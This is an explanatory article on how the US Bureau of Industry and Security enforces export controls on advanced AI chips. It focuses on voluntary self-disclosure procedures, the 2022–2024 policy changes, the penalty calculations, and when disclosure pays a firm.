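# Voluntary self-disclosure and industry reporting in US export enforcement

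## How US chip export controls are enforced, and why the agency depends on what firms report

A firm makes a voluntary self-disclosure (VSD) when it tells the US government, on its own initiative, that it may have broken export rules. Firms send these disclosures to the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE), part of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the EAR has sharply restricted China's access to the advanced chips used to train and run AI systems, and to the machines that make those chips.

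The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces US chip export controls with a small staff, and much of the evidence of violations is in private companies' files. Between 2022 and 2024, BIS changed the benefits to a firm of reporting its own violations or those of others, and the risks of not reporting them.

### What the EAR restricts

An exporter of advanced chips needs a licence from BIS for some destinations, customers and uses. The rules of October 2022 required one for sales to China, and BIS tightened them a year later. The aim, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to limit China's ability to obtain technologies that would modernise its military.

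Whether a chip sale needs a licence depends on who owns the customer as well as where the customer is. BIS confirmed this in guidance of May 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) summarises. An advanced chip normally needs a licence anywhere outside the United States if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. A sale to a data centre in Malaysia can therefore need a licence purely because of who owns it.

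During 2026 BIS has both loosened and tightened the rules. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to export chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 directly to China and Macau. BIS now reviews those applications case by case. The exporter must certify, among other things, that its shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers, and that the buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely.

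In November BIS issued a rule on rented computing power, which it had treated since 2009 as outside the EAR. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that will provide a large volume of computing to a company with its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the EAR's measure of computing speed, which is roughly the combined output of 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule. The November rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

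Whether a chipmaking tool needs an export licence can depend on what the buyer will make with it. It can also depend on who the buyer is, because the Entity List names foreign parties to which specified exports need a licence. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* records that in 2025 the agency also began to require licences for tools going to Korean- and Taiwanese-owned plants in China, which had previously received them without a licence.

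Under these rules, facts about the buyer's parent company, tenants or production lines can make one shipment legal and an identical one illegal. The seller is usually the first party, other than the buyer and its associates, with a chance to learn those facts.

### Violations, civil and criminal

Part 764 of the EAR, BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, lists the violations. The simplest is exporting an item without a required licence. A firm may also need a separate licence to send the item from one foreign country to another (a re-export) or to hand it to a different user within the same foreign country (an in-country transfer). A firm also commits a violation if it causes or assists somebody else's violation, attempts or conspires to commit one, makes false statements to BIS, or fails to keep the records the EAR requires.

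The rules also prohibit buying, selling, storing, transporting, financing or servicing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. This violation, called acting with knowledge, matters a good deal for chips. A server maker that sold its machines lawfully breaks the rules if it later repairs one that it knows smugglers took to China, even if it took no part in the smuggling.

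Under the U.S. Code, an export violation is a crime only if the person acted "willfully", which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The Justice Department prosecutes these crimes, and the maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. BIS can impose civil penalties itself for each violation without proving wilfulness, and it can also bar a firm from exporting. In an older version of its penalty guidelines, BIS (2011) observed that many violations involve no more than negligence or carelessness, although some, such as acting with knowledge, are defined partly by the person's state of mind.

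Misreading the rules can thus be expensive. Michael Ford, a trade consultant, cites Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment. The company believed that further assembly in South Korea had turned its machines into foreign-made goods outside the EAR. BIS disagreed, counted 56 violations in shipments to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List, and announced a $252 million settlement in February 2026.

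Most matters have milder outcomes. In fiscal 2025 BIS issued 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions, while its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions, for everything from chip technology to firearms and stolen vehicles. Many firms with something to disclose are therefore reporting an error, and they risk a warning letter or a civil penalty. But a firm cannot always tell at the outset whether its employees made an error or committed a crime, and a disclosure does not stop OEE from referring the matter to prosecutors.

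### What firms can see and agents cannot

Suppose a US server maker sells 300 machines to a distributor in a country to which it can export them without a licence. The distributor then resells them to a company in Shenzhen. OEE's agents can look up the export filing, but it shows a lawful sale. The server maker has the purchase order, the emails, its file on the distributor, and the serial number of every machine. Some months later, it may also receive a request for a spare part that gives a serial number from that order and an address in China. Any of these records could start an investigation, but OEE gets them only if the firm sends them or agents already know enough to ask.

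BIS also gathers information itself, mainly through end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them after shipment. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of them. Representative Kamlager-Dove, in *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*, put the number of such officers in recent years at only 11, which would mean roughly 150 checks a year for each. The checks also rely on the licensing system. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes them as a way to vet a licence application before approval or to verify a licensed shipment afterwards. When smugglers never apply for a licence, there is no application to prompt a check.

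Prompt reporting also matters because a chip exported without a licence may still be in a warehouse or on a ship. BIS's procedures allow a firm in that position to report by telephone first and in writing later. In *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), BIS argued that a firm's silence can add to the harm of the original violation by preventing the government from limiting the damage in ways the firm could not.

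Self-disclosure comes from firms that handle controlled goods in good faith, or carelessly, and later find something wrong. A company that exists to smuggle chips will not report itself to OEE, and an honest manufacturer has nothing to report if its distributor lied and no odd service request ever arrives. Reports about other companies can uncover somewhat more, since a competitor or supplier may notice what a smuggler hides.

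### When reporting is a force multiplier

"Force multiplier" is a military term for anything that lets the same number of people accomplish more. Whether reporting by firms deserves the name depends on three quantities:

- *L*, the useful leads gained: reports that open a case, widen one or let agents stop a shipment, and that agents would not otherwise have had in time.
- *S*, the agent hours saved, mostly because the firm has already collected the documents and interviewed its own staff.
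- *H*, the agent hours spent on reading, sorting and answering reports, including all the ones that lead nowhere.

If *S* is greater than *H*, reporting saves the office time as well as producing leads. If *H* is greater, each lead takes a net (*H* − *S*) / *L* hours, which should be compared with the time needed to get a lead from another source, such as end-use checks or informants. In an invented example, an office receives 100 reports and spends three hours handling each, so *H* is 300. Four reports prove useful, and the firm's own inquiry saves agents 50 hours on each, so *S* is 200. The office spends a net 100 hours, or 25 per lead, which may well be less than another source would require. If handling took only one hour per report, *H* would be 100 and the office would save a net 100 hours.

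A count of disclosures is therefore not very informative by itself. If it rises because firms report more paperwork errors, *H* increases but *L* barely changes. BIS evidently had this in mind when it gave minor disclosures a shorter route, because it wanted to resolve small violations quickly so that OEE could spend its "limited resources" on serious ones.

The export enforcement arm of BIS has modest resources. Its head, David Peters, told a House subcommittee in February that it had $87 million in fiscal 2025, that its resources were "spread thin", and that violators exploit its limited numbers (*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, put the fiscal 2026 figures at $122 million and 299 positions, and asked Congress for $301 million and 669 positions for 2027 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The positions include analysts as well as agents.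 Most field offices have about 10 to 12 agents, a former senior agent said in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025).

Kessler also testified that enforcement officials already have more cases and leads than they can handle. An office with a backlog gains little from another lead unless it is better than the ones it has, so a good disclosure may help OEE more by saving time than by alerting it to a violation. Information also does not guarantee action. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported allegations by former Commerce officials that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. If they are right, at least some of the enforcement shortfall arose after the evidence had arrived, and incentives to report cannot fix that part.

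The agency's relations with industry also affect how much firms report. Powers writes in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. Firms that find the rules harder to follow may commit more violations and also recognise fewer of them, and they can't disclose violations they don't recognise.

### The position before 2022

Until 2022 BIS encouraged disclosure by reward alone. Under the penalty guidelines then in force, BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* (2016), a firm that filed a VSD received credit that lowered its civil penalty. As BIS later put it, a firm that found a serious violation and chose not to disclose it was only forgoing that credit. The guidelines did treat concealment as an aggravating factor, which raises the penalty, but under a note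 in that section, failure to file a VSD did not count as concealment. Nor was it a violation in itself, as lying to an investigator was.

A firm that thought discovery unlikely could therefore fix the problem without reporting it. If agents never investigated, it paid no penalty. If they did, it faced about the same penalty as a firm that had never noticed the problem. Under the guidelines, a firm weighing its expected penalties had the least reason to report the violations that agents were least likely to find.

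Firms with only small errors to report had a different reason to hold back, which was the time a disclosure took. BIS used the same procedure for every disclosure, however serious the violation, so a filing mistake could require as detailed an account as an illegal shipment. OEE then had to spend time reading it.

BIS altered both features in three policy memoranda and then a rule, for which BIS gives these dates:

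- 30 June 2022: *Further Strengthening Our Administrative Enforcement Program* created a fast track for minor violations and introduced settlements without a fine.
- 18 April 2023: *Clarifying Our Policy Regarding Voluntary Self-Disclosures and Disclosures Concerning Others* made deliberate silence about a significant violation an aggravating factor and offered credit for reporting others.
- 16 January 2024: *Further Enhancements to Our Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* let firms report minor violations briefly, by email and in quarterly batches.
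- 16 September 2024: a final rule wrote these policies into the EAR, deleted the note on concealment and changed how OEE calculates penalties.

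## How a self-disclosure is filed and sorted

Section 764.5 of the EAR sets out the procedure for self-disclosure. A firm that finds a possible violation must first decide whether it is minor or significant, because that determines how much the firm must submit and how much attention OEE will give the case.

| | Minor or technical violation | Significant violation |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm sends | One short report | A brief notice, then a full narrative with documents |
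| Review of past exports | None, unless OEE asks | Five years recommended |
| Firm's deadline | None; it can report quarterly | 180 days from the notice |
| OEE's target | A letter within about 60 days | No fixed time |
| Possible results | No action or a warning letter | Five outcomes, up to referral for prosecution |

A report counts as a VSD only if OEE receives it before any US agency has learned substantially the same information from another source and opened an inquiry. A firm can't tell whether that has happened, so it has a reason to report quickly. Senior management must also know about the disclosure and authorise it, so an employee who reports the company without permission is giving OEE a tip rather than a VSD.

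### Minor violations: a spreadsheet and a letter

BIS's examples of minor violations include immaterial errors in export filings, records lost to a flood or a computer virus, and use of the wrong licence exception (a standing permission to export without a licence) when another would have applied. None of these examples involves aggravating factors.

The firm emails OEE a report with "abbreviated" in the subject line. The report gives a contact and describes the violations, including the destinations, the parties and the value of the goods. A list or spreadsheet will do. In its guidance for filers, *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, the Bureau of Industry and Security also asks for the cause, any remedial steps, and an explanation of why the violations are not significant. The firm need not attach the usual documents or review its past exports unless OEE's director asks.

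BIS introduced the 60-day target in its June 2022 memorandum and the short report in January 2024. Until then, most companies submitted a five-year review with every disclosure, according to a speech by Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Firms can also combine minor violations from the preceding quarter in one report. The law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Policy Memo on the Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* traces this bundling to the April 2023 memorandum, which allowed it for violations close together in time. BIS already accepted emailed disclosures before 2024, but it now urges firms to use email because emailed submissions are easier to track.

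For example, a shipping clerk at a maker of laboratory power supplies misreads a column and enters slightly wrong values in 40 export filings between July and September. None of the shipments needs a licence. In October the firm corrects the filings with the Census Bureau and emails OEE a 40-row spreadsheet, with a paragraph explaining the cause and the check it has added. OEE normally replies within 60 days. It may send a no-action letter or a warning letter, neither of which carries a fine. A warning letter describes the apparent violation and urges the firm to comply.

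With the short report, OEE does not have to read shipping papers for all 40 sales or a review of five years of exports. But an official still has to read the spreadsheet closely enough to notice if one of the 40 buyers is a Chinese military laboratory, and has less information to work from without those documents.

The quarterly limit also works poorly for long-running errors. If the clerk had made the same mistake for three years, most of the violations would fall outside the preceding quarter, and the firm would presumably have to report the older ones separately or ask OEE what to do.

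### Significant violations: notice first, narrative later

When a violation is significant, the firm should notify OEE as soon as possible, before it knows all the facts. The notice names a contact and describes the general nature and extent of the suspected violations. OEE then confirms in writing the date it received the notice.

If the full narrative arrives on time, OEE treats everything in it as disclosed on the date of the firm's initial notice, including violations the firm discovered later. The firm can therefore still get credit for disclosing those violations if agents hear about them from someone else in the meantime.

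OEE must receive the narrative within 180 days. The firm uses it to explain what happened, when and how, identify everyone involved, list the items and their value, and describe its review and any steps to prevent a repeat. It attaches supporting papers, such as invoices, shipping documents and internal emails, and keeps the rest in case OEE asks for them. A company official certifies that the contents are true to the best of the official's knowledge.

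BIS recommends that the review go back five years but does not require it. A shorter review costs less, but the firm gets no credit for violations it misses, and agents may find them later.

A firm that needs more time must ask before the deadline. It must show that it started promptly, has worked as quickly as could be expected and has considered interim fixes, and it must propose a timetable. OEE's director can attach conditions to an extension, such as an agreement to "toll" the statute of limitations, which pauses the government's time limit for bringing a case. Without one, a slow internal review could use up the time OEE has left to charge the firm. Missing the deadline is not a violation, but it can reduce or eliminate the credit for disclosing.

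Since June 2022 BIS has assigned a special agent and one of its lawyers to each disclosure that does not go on the fast track. In the most serious cases the Justice Department assigns a lawyer too, Axelrod said in a speech published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022). The disclosing firm's inquiry saves agents some work, but the firm chose which documents to attach and whom to question, so agents have to test its account. They may also need evidence from foreign companies that have no duty to answer the firm's questions.

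### How a significant case ends

After investigating, OEE can do any of the following:

- take no action, and tell the firm so;
- issue a warning letter;
- send a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations, and try to settle;
- issue a formal charging letter if the parties do not settle, which starts a case before an administrative law judge;
- refer the matter to the Justice Department for prosecution.

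A firm has good reason to settle before OEE issues a formal charging letter. The earlier, proposed letter is private, but since June 2022 BIS has published formal letters as soon as it files them. When a case settles early, BIS also generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction.

The June 2022 memorandum introduced settlements without a fine. BIS uses them for violations that deserve more than a warning letter but are not egregious (its term for particularly serious cases) and have not seriously harmed national security. It imposes an order denying the firm the right to export, but suspends the order as long as the firm meets conditions such as training staff and improving its compliance programme. BIS hoped these settlements would help clear pending cases. They also let it deal with violations for which a fine would be too small to deter anyone.

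In the same memorandum, BIS ended "no admit, no deny" settlements, in which a firm accepted a penalty without admitting the facts. A firm must now admit the underlying conduct to get the lower penalty for settling or to settle without a fine. Axelrod argued that other companies could learn from a clear account of what went wrong.

A firm deciding whether to disclose has to consider that it may later need to make a public admission. *Changes to OEE enforcement policy and voluntary self-disclosure calculus* (2022), in the trade journal Export Compliance Manager, pointed to the legal consequences and bad publicity of an admission. The article also noted that many other agencies had tried to abolish settlements without admissions, and left open whether OEE would do any better.

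In the preamble to its September 2024 rule, BIS listed policies that came from the memoranda. The list includes settlements without a fine but not the admission requirement, so a later head of enforcement could probably drop that requirement without amending the EAR.

### Equipment that the firm can no longer touch

Apart from any concern about penalties, a firm may have to tell BIS about a violation to carry on its business. Section 764.2(e) bans acting with knowledge of a violation, so even a manufacturer that wants to collect an illegally exported machine and lock it in a warehouse needs permission first.

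If a firm has a contract to service the machine, repairing it would be a new violation, and refusing might breach the contract. Only BIS can give the firm permission, and the firm's request has to describe the original violation. By contrast, a firm that sold chips and owes the buyer nothing more can comply with the ban by doing nothing, so the ban gives it little reason to come forward.

The firm applies to the Office of Exporter Services, a separate office within BIS, and sends OEE a copy. It must specify each activity that it wants to carry out. BIS changed this procedure during 2024:

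- Anyone can now apply, including a company that has not filed a VSD. A data centre that discovers it has bought smuggled servers can notify OEE and ask to keep using them. If the data centre does not believe that it committed a violation, it can ask OEE not to treat the notice as a VSD.
- A firm that has disclosed an illegal export can bring the item back to the United States after simply notifying OEE. Once the item has returned, the firm can deal with it under the ordinary rules.
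- An error in an export filing, with no other violation, requires only a notice and a corrected filing.
- OEE now helps the Office of Exporter Services to review requests, which should speed up decisions.

The changes for returns and filing errors save time for both sides because OEE no longer reviews requests in those cases. Other requests still go through two offices. In its January 2024 memorandum, BIS had promised only that OEE would normally recommend approval for returns, and BIS's web guidance still describes that older policy.

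Permission covers only what the firm does next. BIS can still penalise the original violation, and the firm may need separate authorisation to send the item to a third country. In *Exporters Should Approach Self-Disclosure With Caution*, Sandberg-Zakian, Shah and Carlson (2024), lawyers who advise companies at Covington & Burling, say permission is often a valuable benefit of disclosing because it can let a firm resume paused business. But they also warn that an early request may commit a firm to statements it has not finished checking. The officials who will decide whether to charge the firm now take a closer interest in those requests.

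### Servers at an Entity List company

In the earlier example, a server maker's distributor resold 300 machines to a company in Shenzhen. Suppose this company is on the Entity List, and the maker learns where the machines are when the company asks for a spare part. The maker then finds an email in which the distributor told one of the maker's sales managers about the resale before the machines shipped. The maker may therefore have broken the rules itself. The manager's knowledge and the buyer's identity both point to aggravating factors.

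The maker refuses to supply the part, stops dealing with the distributor and emails OEE an initial notice on 1 March. Its full narrative is due by 28 August. Meanwhile, its lawyers interview the sales team, match serial numbers to shipments and go through five years of the distributor's orders. They find another 60 machines that went the same way. If the narrative arrives on time, OEE will treat those shipments as disclosed on 1 March too.

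The maker would also like its machines back. It only has to notify OEE to return them to the United States, but the company in Shenzhen may well refuse to give them up. If the maker wanted to keep them at a depot in Singapore instead, it would have to apply for permission under the section 764.2(e) procedure and for authorisation to move them there.

The agent on the case starts with names, dates, serial numbers and emails that might otherwise have taken months to collect. The agent still has to establish what the distributor knew, whether the sales manager acted alone and where the machines are now, and some of the evidence for this is in China.

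The maker cannot count on a warning letter either. Based on BIS's settlement with Exyte, a company that builds chip plants, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects BIS to impose civil penalties even on companies that disclosed when a case is closely tied to matters such as Entity List parties or semiconductors, particularly if the company's compliance programme was weak.

### Where the line between the tracks falls

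The choice of track depends on aggravating factors, but BIS has not been consistent about which ones count. Section III of its penalty guidelines has four:

- **A:** a wilful or reckless violation;
- **B:** awareness of the conduct, including by managers who should have known about it;
- **C:** harm to the aims of export controls, such as national security;
- **D:** a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation.

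Under section 764.5, a violation is minor if it has no aggravating factors "as defined in section III(A)" of the guidelines. Read literally, that means factor A alone. But in the preamble to the same rule, BIS referred to any aggravating factor in the guidelines, and on its website it tells firms to explain why factors A to C do not apply.

The discrepancy could matter for chips. Suppose an exporter misclassifies an advanced chip through an honest mistake and ships a crate of them to a Chinese military laboratory. On a literal reading, the violation is minor because nobody acted wilfully or recklessly, and the exporter can report it in a spreadsheet and expect a letter within 60 days. Under the preamble or the web guidance, the same shipment is a significant violation because it harms national security.

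BIS almost certainly meant the broader test. Thompson Hine, summarising the January 2024 memorandum, had already placed the aggravating factors as a group in "Section III(A)", so the phrase probably refers loosely to all of them. The literal reading is also hard to reconcile with the guidelines, under which OEE may answer a VSD with a warning letter "provided that no aggravating factors exist". Nor would it help the exporter much, because OEE's director can demand a full narrative if he or she suspects any aggravating factor.

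BIS corrected the rule a month later but left the phrase unchanged. The Federal Register's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions; Correction* (2024) changed only an instruction about which paragraphs to amend. The phrase was still in section 764.5 on 10 December 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764* showed no amendment to the section since 16 September 2024.

Firms have to use judgement even under the broader test. If a manager at the power-supply company noticed the wrong values in July and did nothing until October, factor B might apply to 40 otherwise harmless errors. Repeated mistakes can also look like a "pattern of conduct", which OEE considers under factor A. OEE does make some allowance when many violations result from a single inadvertent error.

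According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Announces Further Updates to OEE's Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process for Minor Violations* (2024), BIS has also described minor violations in plainer terms, as good-faith misreadings of the rules and wrong boxes ticked on forms. But a misreading can lead to a serious violation, as the Applied Materials case showed.

BIS tells a firm that is unsure whether a violation is significant to follow the procedure for significant violations. This is usually sensible for the firm, because the initial notice is short, secures an early disclosure date and leaves 180 days to investigate. Wrongly choosing the short report for minor violations is riskier. Sandberg-Zakian and colleagues warn that OEE may demand the full narrative, in which case the firm would lose some goodwill, or may close the case and reopen it when new facts emerge. They also see a risk in filing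 a full narrative, which may seem to concede that aggravating factors are present and is likely to attract closer scrutiny. A firm can reduce that risk by arguing in the narrative that there are no aggravating factors.

When a doubtful case goes through the longer process, OEE has to read a full narrative and assign an agent and a lawyer. The fast track therefore saves the most time on violations that firms are already confident are trivial.

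## What disclosure saves a firm and what silence costs it

A firm that finds a significant violation usually has no legal duty to report it, but since April 2023 a firm that deliberately stays silent has risked a higher penalty for the original violation.

### The April 2023 memorandum

BIS had hoped that its June 2022 reforms would encourage disclosure. Ten months later, the number of voluntary self-disclosures had not materially changed, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Updates Policy to Incentivize Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Significant EAR Violations*. Axelrod, still head of export enforcement, then wrote in a memorandum that a firm that disclosed a significant violation would get a "sharply reduced" penalty, while one that deliberately did not disclose it would risk a "sharply increased" one. Thompson Hine noted that he was not seeking more reports of minor violations.

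BIS called this a clarification because it had not amended the penalty guidelines, which still contained the note that failure to file a VSD was not concealment. Dechert's *A New Risk Calculus* (2023) explains that BIS relied on a different part of the guidelines, under which OEE considered a firm's compliance programme, including whether the firm responded to a problem by filing a VSD. OEE could count this "general factor" for or against a firm, and BIS announced that it would now count it against firms that found a significant violation and did not report it.

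The September 2024 rule gave the policy a firmer basis. BIS deleted the note, made deliberate non-disclosure a separate aggravating factor (Factor D), and added a sentence on non-disclosure to the compliance-programme factor, now Factor F. OEE can therefore count a single decision not to disclose under both factors. The firm may also get less credit for its remedial response, a mitigating factor, because OEE considers whether the firm undertook to file a VSD.

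BIS removed the only sentence that said silence is not concealment, so a firm can no longer point to an explicit assurance. The law firm Steptoe read the new rule as confirming that point, which is doubtful given the removal. Still, concealment continues to mean a deliberate effort to hide conduct in order to mislead officials or others involved, and failing to report probably falls short of that.

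BIS justified Factor D by citing the harm that silence can do and by arguing that a decision to hide a serious violation is evidence of how committed the firm is to compliance. It added that the change would let OEE bring charges over some conduct that might otherwise have ended in a warning letter.

### What counts as deliberate silence

Factor D applies when a firm "uncovers a significant apparent violation" of its own and chooses not to file a VSD. It does not apply to a firm that never noticed its violation, however careless the firm was, or to one that learned only of somebody else's. In the earlier server maker example, an email showed that a sales manager knew about the resale to Shenzhen before the machines shipped. Without that knowledge, the maker might not have committed a violation, and Factor D would not have applied to its silence about its distributor.

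In the guidelines, "apparent" covers possible violations as well as actual ones, so a firm cannot safely wait until it is certain of a violation before disclosing.

Lawyers objected in 2023 that "significant" was too vague. K&L Gates' *US Government to Penalize Failures to Disclose Possible Export Control Violations* (2023) noted that the memorandum described such violations only as reflecting potential harm to national security. ArentFox Schiff, another law firm, suspected that BIS would read the phrase broadly because it had brought so much chip-related activity under the EAR in October 2022. The 2024 rule tied the word to the aggravating factors, which helps in many cases but leaves chip exporters little room to argue that a violation is not significant. Under Factor C, OEE considers how sensitive the item is, why the EAR control it and what restrictions apply to the recipient, so an unlicensed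 shipment of advanced chips to China will seldom look minor.

### How OEE could show that a firm chose not to report

The best evidence would be a document in which managers discuss whether to tell BIS and decide not to. OEE may rarely get one, because firms tend to make this decision with their lawyers, and attorney-client privilege usually lets them withhold the advice, though not the underlying facts.

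OEE can also infer from a firm's actions that it decided not to disclose. Suppose the server maker finds the sales manager's email in March, dismisses the manager, drops the distributor and starts checking buyers' addresses. Eighteen months later, agents learn of the sale from someone else, and the maker still hasn't disclosed it. The steps it took count in its favour as a remedial response, but they also show that it knew what had happened, and it would struggle to argue otherwise.

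Other cases are harder, such as when a firm's compliance staff concluded in good faith that the sale needed no licence or that the violation was minor, or when the firm was still investigating when the agents called. BIS has set no date after which a delay in sending the initial notice counts as a decision not to disclose. Factor D also does not specify whose choice counts as the firm's. If a mid-level employee conceals an audit finding, OEE would presumably look at what supervisors and managers knew, as it does under Factor B.

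OEE seldom has to prove its case to a judge, because the guidelines cover settlements. It only needs enough evidence to persuade the firm to settle. A firm that contests the case may face more charges, and OEE may seek a larger penalty than the guidelines would produce.

### The base penalty

OEE calculates a civil penalty in two steps. It sets a base penalty for each violation, then moves it up or down for the aggravating, mitigating and general factors. The base depends on whether the firm disclosed and whether the case is egregious:

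| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in a VSD | Up to half the transaction value | Up to half the statutory maximum |
| Not disclosed | Up to the transaction value | Up to the statutory maximum |

The statutory maximum civil penalty is twice the transaction value or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The Department of Commerce's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* (2024) sets the fixed sum at $374,474, which was still in force in June 2026. The maximum is therefore twice the value for any transaction above about $187,000.

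OEE's director decides which cases count as egregious. Before September 2024 the assistant secretary for export enforcement also had to agree, but BIS dropped that step because the assistant secretary already signs the final settlement orders.

Until the same date, BIS also capped the base penalty in non-egregious cases. The caps made a very large difference to a single transaction worth $100 million:

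| | Before September 2024 | Since September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, disclosed | $125,000 | Up to $50 million |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | $250,000 | Up to $100 million |
| Egregious, disclosed | Up to $100 million | Up to $100 million |
| Egregious, not disclosed | Up to $200 million | Up to $200 million |

BIS used the $125,000 figure to argue that the caps were too low to deter violations or to make firms invest in compliance. But removing the caps raised the possible penalty for firms that disclose as well as for those that don't, and both non-egregious figures rose 400-fold. BIS answered that OEE would still reduce the base penalty for mitigating factors where appropriate.

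The old caps applied to each violation, so the total depended on how many shipments a firm split its sales into. If it had sent the same $100 million of goods in 100 shipments of $1 million, the old base penalty would have been $12.5 million with disclosure and $25 million without. Today the limits are $50 million and $100 million, regardless of the number of shipments.

For some small sales, however, the change reduced the savings from disclosure. BIS used to set the base penalty for undisclosed, non-egregious violations from a schedule that rounded values up, so a $100,000 sale had a base penalty of $170,000. The maximum is now $100,000. If the firm disclosed the violation, the base penalty was $50,000, which is now the maximum. Disclosure used to save the firm $120,000 and now saves at most $50,000.

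### When disclosure pays

A firm that has found a violation can compare the two choices with four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that OEE will learn of the violation if the firm says nothing;
- *U*, the penalty if OEE catches the firm after it has stayed silent;
- *D*, the penalty if the firm discloses (not to be confused with Factor D);
- *K*, the other costs of disclosing.

Silence has an expected cost of *p* × *U*. Disclosure costs *D* + *K* for certain. A firm that cares only about expected cost should disclose if

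*p* × *U* > *D* + *K*,

which is the same as

*p* > (*D* + *K*) / *U*.

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The table gives it for the $100 million transaction, assuming OEE imposes the full amount the matrix allows. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Case | *D* | *K* | *U* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious either way | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Egregious either way | 100 | 0 | 200 | 50% |
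| Silence makes the case egregious | 50 | 0 | 200 | 25% |
| Not egregious, with other costs | 50 | 10 | 100 | 60% |
| Silence makes the case egregious, with other costs | 50 | 10 | 200 | 30% |

The matrix halves the penalty for a firm that discloses. On that basis alone, a firm has reason to disclose only if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 50%. If staying silent would also turn an ordinary case into an egregious one, the threshold falls to 25%. Factor D can also have a smaller effect, because OEE can raise a penalty above the base without finding the case egregious. If OEE added 20% to the $100 million base penalty, the threshold would be 50/120, or about 42%.

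*K* includes lawyers' fees, managers' time, the five-year review, the public admission that a settlement may require and any added risk of prosecution. It also includes a longer regulatory record, because OEE considers earlier warning letters when it sets penalties. In 2024 BIS removed the five-year limit on how far back OEE looks. A disclosure that ends in a warning letter could therefore raise the penalty for a future violation.

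For some firms *K* is negative. A toolmaker may need BIS's permission to service an illegally exported machine and resume a profitable contract. If permission is worth $15 million and the other costs of disclosing come to $5 million, *K* is −$10 million, and the threshold in the ordinary case falls from 50% to 40%.

By removing the caps, BIS strengthened the incentive to disclose large violations. Suppose *K* is $2 million. Under the old caps, a firm with a non-egregious $100 million violation would have paid $2.125 million, including the base penalty, if it disclosed, and a base penalty of at most $250,000 if it stayed silent and was caught. Disclosure would have cost more even if detection were certain, unless the firm feared that OEE would find the case egregious. At the new limits, disclosure costs less than silence on average if the chance of detection is above 52%. Disclosure still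 halves the base penalty, but that half is now large enough to outweigh the legal bills.

These thresholds are high given how little of the trade BIS sees. If a firm puts its chance of being caught at 5%, *U* must be more than 20 times *D* + *K* before disclosure pays. For a large transaction, the widest gap in the matrix is fourfold, between $50 million and $200 million, so threats alone will not persuade that firm to disclose.

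OEE can also widen the gap by lowering the penalty for firms that disclose, because every figure in the matrix is an upper limit. If it fined a disclosing firm $10 million rather than $50 million, and *U* were $200 million, the threshold would be 5% before other costs. If it sent the firm a warning letter, *D* would be zero. Lowering penalties for firms that disclose can encourage disclosure as much as raising them for firms that don't, as long as firms can count on the leniency when they decide.

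Firms have to guess *p*, and many will be more cautious than the model assumes. A small company may disclose at a much lower *p* if a $100 million penalty would bankrupt it. Axelrod also tried to raise firms' estimates of *p*. In a January 2024 speech, quoted in the trade newsletter WTTL's *Axelrod Announces Self-Disclosure Updates*, he warned companies that if they did not report themselves, a competitor might.

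### Where Factor D adds nothing

OEE cannot use aggravating factors to raise a penalty above the statutory maximum. Suppose a manager knowingly ships $100 million of chips to a Chinese military supplier. The case is egregious because the conduct was wilful, managers knew about it and it harmed national security. If the firm stays silent and agents find out, OEE can set the base penalty at the statutory maximum of $200 million without considering Factor D. Factor D cannot increase that penalty, so the threshold is 50% with or without it.

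Penalties can reach that ceiling, as in the Applied Materials settlement, which Peters (2026) described as a statutory maximum penalty. Factor D could still matter in such a case if it stopped OEE from reducing the penalty because of mitigating factors, or if it helped justify an order denying the firm the right to export, which the limit on fines does not affect. In purely financial terms, though, Factor D gives the firms with the worst violations the least extra reason to disclose.

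Factor D, which covers non-disclosure, would have its greatest effect in a case that is egregious only because the firm kept quiet. An apparent drafting mistake makes it unclear whether OEE can use the factor that way. When OEE's director decides whether a case is egregious, the guidelines give "substantial weight" to four factors, with particular emphasis on the first three, A to C. They identify the fourth as "D ('individual characteristics')", but in September 2024 BIS gave the letter D to non-disclosure and moved individual characteristics, such as the firm's size and record, to E.

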